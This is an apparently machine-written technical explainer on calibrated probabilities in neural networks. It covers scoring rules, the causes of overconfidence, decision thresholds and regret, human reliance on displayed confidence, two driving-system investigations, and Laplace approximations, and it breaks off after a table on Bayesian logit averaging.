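# Calibrated uncertainty in neural networks and the decision to deploy them

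## What it means for a network's probabilities to be honest

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks output probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a scan shows a tumour or a 15% chance that the shape ahead is a pedestrian. Such a network is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers turn out to be right, so about 80% of the scans given an 80% chance of showing a tumour do show one. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where anyone can compare the forecast chances of rain with how often it rained. Calibration matters because people and machines act on the probabilities. A hospital may, for instance, send a doctor only the scans on which the network is unsure. If the network is too confident in its answers, the doctor won't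 see some of the scans it gets wrong.

### From logits to probabilities

A classifier is a network that chooses among a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

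Suppose a network's logits for cat, dog and toad are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. "Cat" still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but the confidence in "cat" rises by 20 percentage points. The calculation doesn't ensure that either confidence matches how often such predictions are correct.

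A regression network predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. To express uncertainty, it can output two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², which describe a bell-shaped normal distribution. The mean is the central guess, and the standard deviation σ gives the typical size of the error.

The likelihood of an observed outcome is the probability that the model gave to it. For the classifier above, if the animal was in fact a dog, the likelihood is 0.24. For the regression network it is the height of the bell curve at the value y that occurred:

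exp[−(y − μ)² / 2σ²] / √(2πσ²)

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood. Take a forecast of 20 degrees on a day that reaches 23. The log loss is 2.7 if σ = 2 and 18.2 if σ = 0.5, because the narrower distribution penalizes the same 3-degree error much more heavily. Training usually adjusts the weights to lower the average log loss over the training examples, which the literature also calls cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

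### Calibration and sharpness

For an outcome y that is either 0 or 1, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor p perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it issues,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

Here x is the input, and the left side is the mean outcome over all cases that received the probability v. With more than two classes, researchers mostly check a weaker condition that concerns only the top answer. For example, among the cases whose highest probability is 0.7, seven in ten answers should be right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes two networks that are equivalent under this check. Both give the same top probability to "no creature", but they split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal", which may matter for a self-driving car.

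Calibration is a property of groups of cases. Gopalan and Hu point out that two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one gives a 60% chance of rain for a certain day and the other gives 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days. For the same reason, a predictor can be calibrated over a whole population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history.

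A model can also easily be calibrated but useless. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with probability 0.7 every time. It is right seven times in ten, so it is calibrated, but its answer is the same whatever the picture shows. The model lacks sharpness, meaning concentrated predictions. Suppose 45 of 100 scans show disease. One network gives every scan a probability of 0.45. Another gives 0.8 to fifty scans, of which 40 show disease, and 0.1 to the other fifty, of which 5 do. Both are calibrated, but only the second could help anyone decide whom to treat. Sharpness isn't enough by itself either, since a network that gave all 100 scans 0.99 would be very sharp but badly calibrated.

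A probability near one half can arise for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading differs a little and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data would reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which does tolerably on dogs but misclassifies many cats until it is trained on more cat pictures. Calibration does not separate the two, since a probability of 0.5 can match the observed frequency whichever kind of uncertainty produced it. The difference matters considerably to someone deciding whether to collect more data before deployment.

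The expectation in the definition is also taken over a particular population of cases. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, can therefore ruin calibration even if the network stays the same. If the sharper of the two scan-reading networks is moved to a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease instead of 45%, and diseased and healthy scans look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule only about 20% of the scans that receive 0.8 will show disease.

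### Why log loss rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by reporting the probabilities it believes. Log loss is one. If an event has true chance q and the forecaster reports p, the expected log loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, and that point is the minimum. The figures below are for a true chance of 0.7.

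| Reported probability | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

If an event has a 0.70 probability, reporting 0.99 instead of 0.70 lowers the log loss by about 0.35 when the event happens and raises it by 3.40 when it does not, so the expected loss is higher. Even a report of 0.90 does worse on average than one of 0.50. Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration instead. Under the absolute error |y − p|, the honest report of 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0.99 has one of only 0.304. Log loss also rewards sharper predictions when the evidence supports them. Of the two calibrated networks reading 100 scans, the constant one has an average loss of 0.688 and the sharper one 0.413.

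A network's probabilities are honest, in the sense used here, if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In ordinary speech, honesty means not intending to deceive, and each kind of honesty can exist without the other. A doctor who knows that a patient's tumour is malignant but quotes the clinic's base rate, as she does to everybody, deceives the patient with a calibrated number. A sincere optimist whose 99% forecasts fail a third of the time is badly overconfident but deceives no one. Comparing a network's probabilities with outcomes can reveal overconfidence like the optimist's, but a good result does not rule out deception like the doctor's.

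The argument for log loss assumes a forecaster who knows the true probability and can report it. A network in training has finite data and can represent only some functions, so minimising a proper loss need not produce calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for logistic regression, a one-layer model whose probability follows an S-shaped curve. Half the cases belong to class 0, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 for inputs below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps. The model could predict 0.5 for every input and be perfectly calibrated, but a miscalibrated curve has a lower loss, so fitting produces that curve instead.

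Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, for any loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true chance, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities lowers its expected loss. For example, if the predicted event happens in 70% of the cases given 0.90, changing every 0.90 to 0.70 cuts the loss on those cases from 0.765 to 0.611, as in the table.

### How accurate image classifiers came to be overconfident

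In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that small neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this no longer held. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), an imperfect measure of the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85%. A much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the other networks and datasets they tried gave ECEs between 4 and 10%.

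Calibration was worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers), or had a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused the miscalibration. But dividing all the ResNet's logits by a single number, the output temperature, reduced its ECE to 1.26%, which strongly suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall size of the logits.

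Training on log loss can inflate a network's confidence. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the log loss by increasing the logits. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, doubling them cuts the loss on a cat picture from 0.41 to 0.14. On a toad that the network mistakes for a cat, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.41 to 4.14. By this stage the network makes hardly any such mistakes on the training set, so little stops the logits from growing, but it still makes them on the test set.

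In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. After the 150th pass through the data, the average log loss on test images began to climb. The whole rise came from misclassified images, on which the network grew steadily more confident, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Log loss on the training set reaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit. When Mukhoti and colleagues switched to focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, the final layer's weights ended up smaller and the late rise in test loss mostly disappeared. Because they intervened on the training loss, this is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation would be. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit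 Normalization* (2022) documents the same growth of the logits on images unlike anything in the training set.

Stopping training earlier is an obvious remedy, but it can reduce accuracy. In one of the runs that Guo and colleagues plotted, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss was getting worse, so engineers who cared about accuracy had good reason to keep training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, the part that no relabelling of the probabilities can remove. The two are lowest at different points in training, and stopping when the total validation loss is lowest minimises neither.

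Network size only partly explains overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that plain logistic regression tends towards overconfidence even when the true probabilities follow its S-curve, in a setting where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may also matter. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that the optimiser Muon reduced calibration error almost to zero on the training data but left severe overconfidence on the test data. A network's calibration on its training data is therefore poor evidence of its calibration on new data.

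Later studies do not support a general rule that accurate networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions (the small filters that earlier image networks slide across a picture), were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

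Researchers have not settled why the newer designs do better. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older classifiers memorised small datasets, so lowering the training loss was different from lowering the test loss, whereas on massive datasets the two are nearly the same. This is plausible, but one of Minderer and colleagues' experiments does not fit it well. They raised the number of images in a ResNet-based model's preliminary training from 1.3 million to 300 million. After correction with an output temperature, one version of the model had the same calibration error, 0.0185, at 1.3 million images as at 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains the newer designs' advantage instead.

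Some newer networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in a thousand classes. It got 86.2% of the images right with an ECE of 0.094, and its probabilities were too low. A Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. As Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images more severely, the calibration error of the underconfident networks shrank because their accuracy dropped towards their stated confidence. Nobody should count on these two errors cancelling. On all four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were the best calibrated. On skin photographs, the only medical set they corrupted, calibration error rose along with classification error for every design.

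The largest survey, *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), evaluated 117,702 networks and ranked the designs by calibration error on several datasets. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to the ranking on CIFAR-100. Among the thousand most accurate designs, the CIFAR-10 ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet. A buyer therefore learns very little about an architecture's calibration on one dataset from its published record on another.

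## Working out what overconfidence costs in a decision

How much a calibration error matters depends on what people do with the probabilities. Overconfidence that is harmless in one use can be very harmful in another. Anyone who can roughly estimate the harm from each kind of mistake can work out whether the overconfidence matters for a particular use.

### From payoffs to a threshold

A hypothetical hospital system uses a neural network to read scans. It can file the network's answer automatically or hand the scan to a doctor. Filing a right answer has a payoff of 0, filing a wrong one has a payoff of -100, and handing the scan to a doctor has a payoff of -1 because it takes the doctor's time. The table shows these payoffs.

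| | Network's answer is right | Network's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed automatically | U₁₁ = 0 | U₁₀ = −100 |
| Hand over to a doctor | U₀₁ = −1 | U₀₀ = −1 |

If the answer is right with probability p, proceeding has an expected payoff of pU₁₁ + (1 − p)U₁₀, and handing over has one of pU₀₁ + (1 − p)U₀₀. Proceeding is at least as good when

p(U₁₁ − U₀₁) ≥ (1 − p)(U₀₀ − U₁₀)

Solving for p gives a threshold, t*, above which the system should proceed:

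t* = (U₀₀ − U₁₀) / D, where D = (U₀₀ − U₁₀) + (U₁₁ − U₀₁)

Compared with handing over, proceeding loses 99 if the answer is wrong and saves 1 if it is right. So D is 100 and t* is 0.99, and the system should file an answer automatically only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Multiplying all the costs by ten wouldn't change the threshold, because only their relative sizes matter.

The table assumes that the doctor never makes a mistake. If she misread 0.5% of the scans, at a cost of 100 each, handing over would cost 1.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 98.5%.

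### Paying 3 instead of 1

Now suppose the network gives each of its answers a probability of 99.5% on a batch of 10,000 scans, but only 97% of the answers are right. Since 99.5% is above the threshold, the system files them all. The operator expects 50 errors, or a cost of 0.5 per scan. There are actually 300 errors, so the cost is 3 per scan, whereas handing every scan to the doctor would have cost 1 per scan.

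*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) names two guarantees that calibration gives to anyone who acts on a prediction. "No surprises" means that the average cost is what the predictions implied, and "no regrets" means that no other way of acting on the same predictions would have done better. The operator here gets neither, with a surprise of 2.5 per scan and a regret of 2 per scan.

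Regret is the expected payoff lost compared with the best decision available. A general formula for it follows from the threshold rule. If answers with a certain stated probability are right with frequency c, then proceeding beats handing over by c(U₁₁ − U₀₁) − (1 − c)(U₀₀ − U₁₀), which simplifies to D(c − t*). Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call the resulting loss the calibration regret:

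regret = D × |c − t*| if c and the stated probability fall on opposite sides of t*, and 0 otherwise

For the scans this gives 100 × |0.97 − 0.99| = 2, as before. The next table keeps the stated probability at 99.5% and varies how often the network is right.

| Answers that are right | Cost per scan | Cost above the expected 0.5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.2% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
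| 97% | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |

At 99.2%, the network is overconfident and the operator's losses are higher than expected, but proceeding is still the right decision, so the regret is zero.

With a lower threshold, even the 97% network's overconfidence does no harm. If a wrong answer costs only 2 and handing over still costs 1, then D is 2 and t* is 0.5. Both 99.5% and 97% are far above 0.5, so the system should proceed either way, and the calibration regret is zero. The average cost per case is 0.06 instead of the expected 0.01, but knowing the true figure would not have lowered it.

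The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but overconfidence can cause much larger losses when the threshold is high. With t* at 0.99, an underconfident network sends the doctor scans it could have handled, which loses at most 1 per scan, while an overconfident network can lose up to 99 per scan. Overconfidence is therefore usually the more serious error when a mistake is far worse than a check.

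### What calibration guarantees to everyone who uses a forecast

A model's developer often doesn't know its users' payoffs. One person may use a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella and another to decide whether to hold a party outdoors, and they will have different thresholds for acting on it. In Gopalan and Hu's example, someone loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

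Gopalan and Hu prove that if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, then for any set of actions and any payoffs, treating its probabilities as true earns the highest average payoff that any rule based on those probabilities could earn. A rule that uses only the stated probability has to treat all cases with the same stated probability alike. Among the cases given a 30% probability, the event happens 30% of the time, so whatever action is best for a 30% chance is best for that group. Conversely, if trusting the probabilities is optimal for every possible decision, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated.

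Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so a user needs to know how much is at stake in trusting one that is slightly off. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed a measure of this in 2024, the calibration decision loss (CDL). For one decision task, take the best average payoff that any rule based on the stated probabilities could earn, and subtract the average payoff from simply trusting them. The CDL is the largest such difference over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It has a simple relation to the expected calibration error:

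ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

With two actions, the upper bound follows from the regret formula. Regret arises only when t* lies between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so it can't exceed D times the gap between the two. Averaged over all cases, it is at most D × ECE, and D is at most 2 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Gopalan and Hu use an earlier theorem to extend this to any number of actions. For the lower bound, they use a task where the action is to name a number a and the payoff is 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Trusting the forecast then loses the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap, or ECE².

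The bounds are far apart because the same ECE can lead to very different losses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and it rains on 55% of days. The ECE is 0.05. Someone who wins 1 for guessing the weather correctly has no reason to prefer either guess, and if he always guesses "dry" he wins 45% of the time instead of 55%. He loses 0.10 per day, twice the ECE. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the loss is at most about 0.0026 per day in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. Whatever the decision threshold, the error changes the decision only on days when the forecast is less than five points above it, whereas in the first example every forecast is exactly at the threshold.

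A low ECE gives little reassurance when a mistake is a hundred times as bad as a check. The hospital's batch of scans has an ECE of 0.025, lower than most of those that Guo and colleagues measured, but with D at 100 this still permits a regret of up to 2.5 per scan. Giving every scan to the doctor would mean a loss of only 1 per scan. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 from the ECE alone, an operator would need an ECE below 0.001.

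Some other calibration measures give even less protection, because small changes in the stated probability barely affect them. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, so a measure based on the distance to the nearest calibrated forecast is close to zero. But anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. With a payoff of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, trusting this forecaster loses 1 per day, while the ECE is 0.5001. The loss is greater than the ECE, so the upper bound needs the factor of 2, which Hartline and colleagues omit when they quote it.

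Gopalan and colleagues point out that no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL if the competing rule may treat every stated probability differently. They show that the problem becomes manageable if the rule may relabel the probabilities only in ways that preserve their order. An operator who knows the payoffs doesn't need the worst case over all tasks and can estimate the regret at the one threshold that matters.

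Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether such an estimate is useful. They had six pretrained language models flag hate speech in 14 collections of text, using 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They then recalibrated each model with isotonic regression, which replaces the stated probabilities with observed frequencies without reversing their order, and measured how much the decisions improved. The estimated calibration regret predicted the improvement well, with a squared correlation of 0.88. The ECE and three similar measures hardly predicted it. The test covered only one kind of task with two classes, but the result is what we would expect from the formula, since the ECE does not depend on the threshold.

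### Moving the threshold instead

If overconfidence does harm only by putting cases on the wrong side of a threshold, an operator might move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. Suppose the network's answers are right 99% of the time when it assigns them a probability of 99.9%. If the hospital needs answers that are at least 99% likely to be right, it could accept only those with an assigned probability above 99.9% and send the other scans to its doctors.

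Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold removes all the calibration regret as long as the observed frequency never falls when the stated probability rises. If the network were right on 99.3% of scans at a stated 99.5%, but on only 98% of scans at a stated 99.9%, no single cutoff would separate the scans worth filing from the others. Recalibration would still work, because it can assign the second group a lower probability than the first.

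Moving the threshold doesn't save any effort either. To discover that 99.9% really means 99%, the hospital has to compare stated probabilities with outcomes, and recalibration requires the same work. The new threshold also suits only one set of payoffs. A second hospital, where a mistake costs 1,000, needs answers that are right 99.9% of the time and would have to find its own threshold. The first hospital would also still expect an average cost of 0.1 for scans with a stated probability of 99.9%, when the actual average is 1, which makes it hard to budget or to compare the network with a rival. For a single operator with one fixed decision, though, moving the threshold is a good remedy.

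### How a calibrated model can still mislead

The guarantee for calibrated predictions covers only decision rules that use the stated probability and nothing else. Cases with the same stated probability can have very different true risks, and someone who could tell them apart would make better decisions.

Suppose the hospital's network reports 99.2% confidence on a large group of scans, and 99.2% of its answers on them are right. The network is calibrated on this group, and the system files all the scans at an average cost of 0.8. But a tenth of the scans are blurred. The network is right on 93.8% of the blurred scans and 99.8% of the clear ones. Filing a blurred scan costs 6.2 on average, while handing it to the doctor costs 1, so the hospital should hand over the blurred scans. That would lower the average cost to 0.28. The calibrated network therefore has a regret of 0.52 per scan compared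 with a system that knew the true chance of a right answer on each scan.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this problem with the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a stated probability. For the scans it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.06², or 0.000324. The regret also depends on how the true probabilities are distributed, so the grouping loss doesn't determine it exactly. They prove that for a group with observed frequency c and grouping loss G, the regret lies between

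D × max(0, G − V) and (D/2) × [√(G + (c − t*)²) − |c − t*|]

where V is (1 − c)(c − t*) if c is at or above the threshold, and c(t* − c) if it is below. For the scans the limits are 0.03 and 0.81. When c equals t*, V is zero, and any variation at all in the true risks costs something. A shared probability is therefore most treacherous close to the threshold. Far from it, most of the individual cases probably call for the same decision anyway.

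The total regret is the calibration regret plus the regret from grouping, and recalibration removes only the first part. Recalibration can't separate the blurred scans from the clear ones, because its only input is the number 99.2%. In the hate-speech experiments, more elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. The larger gains came from methods that used the text again, such as retraining the model's last layer, or training a second model on both the text and the first model's probability. One version of the second approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within different regions of the data took less computing time but gained less. In the hospital, this would mean one correction for blurred scans and another for clear ones.

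An operator can look for the most obvious groups without these methods. If the hospital already records image quality, it can check the network's accuracy on the blurred scans alone. The hospital will miss any group it hasn't thought to record.

### What people do with an inflated confidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the system applies the threshold automatically. Often, though, a person sees the network's answer and its confidence, then decides whether to accept the answer. The harm from overconfidence then depends on how people respond to the reported confidence.

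*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. In it, 126 people judged which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its displayed confidence averaged 70% for one group of 42 people, 80% for another and 60% for the third.

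People who saw the inflated confidence accepted 70% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 57% in the calibrated group. Their misuse rate, which measures reliance on wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28%. The AI still raised their accuracy, but by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the calibrated group. Only 26% of them recognised that the AI was overconfident. Too little confidence did about as much harm, because people rejected good advice, and their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points.

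Telling people that an AI is overconfident or underconfident is a doubtful substitute for correcting its confidence scores. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 participants this information, along with feedback on each practice answer. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised that it was overconfident, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also came to distrust its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

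Another study reports a larger effect that is harder to interpret. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". However, they counted advice as calibrated if it was right and confident or wrong and hesitant, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong and confident or right and hesitant. The gap between 20 and 2 therefore combines the effects of too much and too little confidence. It also reflects how well the label separated right answers from wrong ones, which is more than calibration requires. Accuracy did drop markedly when the AI was wrong and highly confident, which fits the results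 from the city photographs.

Other evidence points the other way. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, because people don't take probabilities at face value. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. How people respond to a confidence score probably depends on the task and on what else is on the screen. None of these experiments used professionals making decisions with serious consequences, so a hospital would have to test its own doctors.

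### Two investigations of automated driving

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself with a human operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

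Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the car's radar first registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, reclassified her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

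The investigation did not show that the network was overconfident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The changing labels show that the classifications were unstable, but not that the software assigned too high a probability to each one. Better calibrated labels would not by themselves have given the software a way to anticipate a jaywalker. The crash does bear on the cost assigned to handing over control. Setting that cost at 1 assumes that the person taking over is paying attention, but the operator looked back at the road only about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

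A more recent case is closer to the hand-over problem. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. NHTSA is examining whether the software can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance, and whether it then alerts the driver in time to respond. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports nine incidents possibly linked to the problem, including one deadly crash and two with injuries, and six more under examination. A system that carries on as normal when it can no longer see properly would be overconfident in the ordinary sense of the word. But in July NHTSA was still asking Tesla for more data, and its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), refers to a "potential failure". The letter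 does not establish that the software failed in this way, or that miscalibrated probabilities caused any of the crashes.

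## Turning uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the answer

Handing difficult cases to a person works only if the network's confidence is lower on cases it hasn't learned to handle. An ordinary trained network has a single set of weights, and its probabilities don't account for the possibility that a different set would have fitted the training data just as well. Bayesian methods average the predictions from many sets of weights, giving more influence to the sets that are more plausible given the data.

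### Averaging over the weights

Let w stand for all of a network's weights and D for its training data. The prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before training, and is usually a bell curve centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left side is the parameter posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | w) multiplies together the probabilities that a network with weights w gives to the training outcomes, and p(D) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For a new input x, the predictive distribution averages the answers of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

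p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The negative log of the posterior equals, up to a constant, the total log loss on the training data plus a penalty from the prior. With a bell-curve prior, the penalty grows with the squares of the weights, and many engineers already train with such a penalty. Ordinary training therefore looks for the peak of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that using only the resulting network amounts to putting all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights. This makes little difference if the data determine the weights closely, but a network with millions of weights usually has many settings that fit the data about equally well and give different answers on new inputs.

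Suppose three networks fit the hospital's training scans equally well, but for a new scan they put the probability of a tumour at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. If the three are equally plausible, the average probability is about 0.85. A hospital that had trained only the first network would see 0.99 and have no sign that equally good networks disagree.

The averaged probabilities would be calibrated if the true weights had been drawn at random from the prior and the data generated as the likelihood assumes, but nobody believes that about a real network. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that an action can be the best one under a model's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly, so someone still has to compare the predictions with outcomes.

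### A bell curve around the trained network

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network. The posterior covers millions of dimensions and, as *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes, it often has several separate peaks. Researchers have four main ways to approximate the integral.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights μ. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. It is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at μ. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value, the smaller that weight's variance. With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

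The next step is to find out what this means for the logits. The linearised version of the method treats the network as a linear function of its weights near μ:

f_w(x) ≈ f_μ(x) + J(w − μ)

Here J is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each logit changes as each weight changes. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the logit has mean m = f_μ(x) and variance

v = J Σ Jᵀ

For example, a network's last hidden layer might turn a scan into two features, with values 2 and 1. The output layer multiplies them by weights with means 1 and 2 and adds the results, so the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If we treat only these two weights as uncertain, with independent errors and variances of 0.75 and 1, the Jacobian is the pair of features, and v = 2² × 0.75 + 1² × 1 = 4.

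A 50-layer ResNet has about 25 million weights, so the covariance matrix for all of them has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up 2,500 terabytes at four bytes each. The time needed to invert such a matrix or sample from it often grows with the cube of the number of weights (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*). One shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which needs one variance per weight and a single extra pass through the training data. Another is to treat only the last layer as uncertain, as in the example. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, avoided storing the matrix by drawing samples with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. This made the linearised method feasible for the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet without assuming that the weights vary independently.

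The last-layer shortcut adds little computing time. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds and the last-layer version took 1.7. A diagonal approximation over all the layers took 100 seconds because it ran 20 sampled networks.

All these versions describe the posterior near one trained network. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, objects that good settings of the weights often lie along curved valleys, which a single bell curve fits poorly. A single bell curve also cannot represent a second peak elsewhere in the posterior.

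### What a logit of 4 is worth

With two classes, one logit z is enough, and the probability is sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The average of this function over a Gaussian logit has no exact formula. The standard approximation is

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

It works because the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative curve of a Gaussian distribution, for which the average does have an exact formula. The table shows the result for a logit with mean 4.

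| Logit variance v | Reduced logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.982 |
| 0.04 | 3.97 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 0.924 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.579 |

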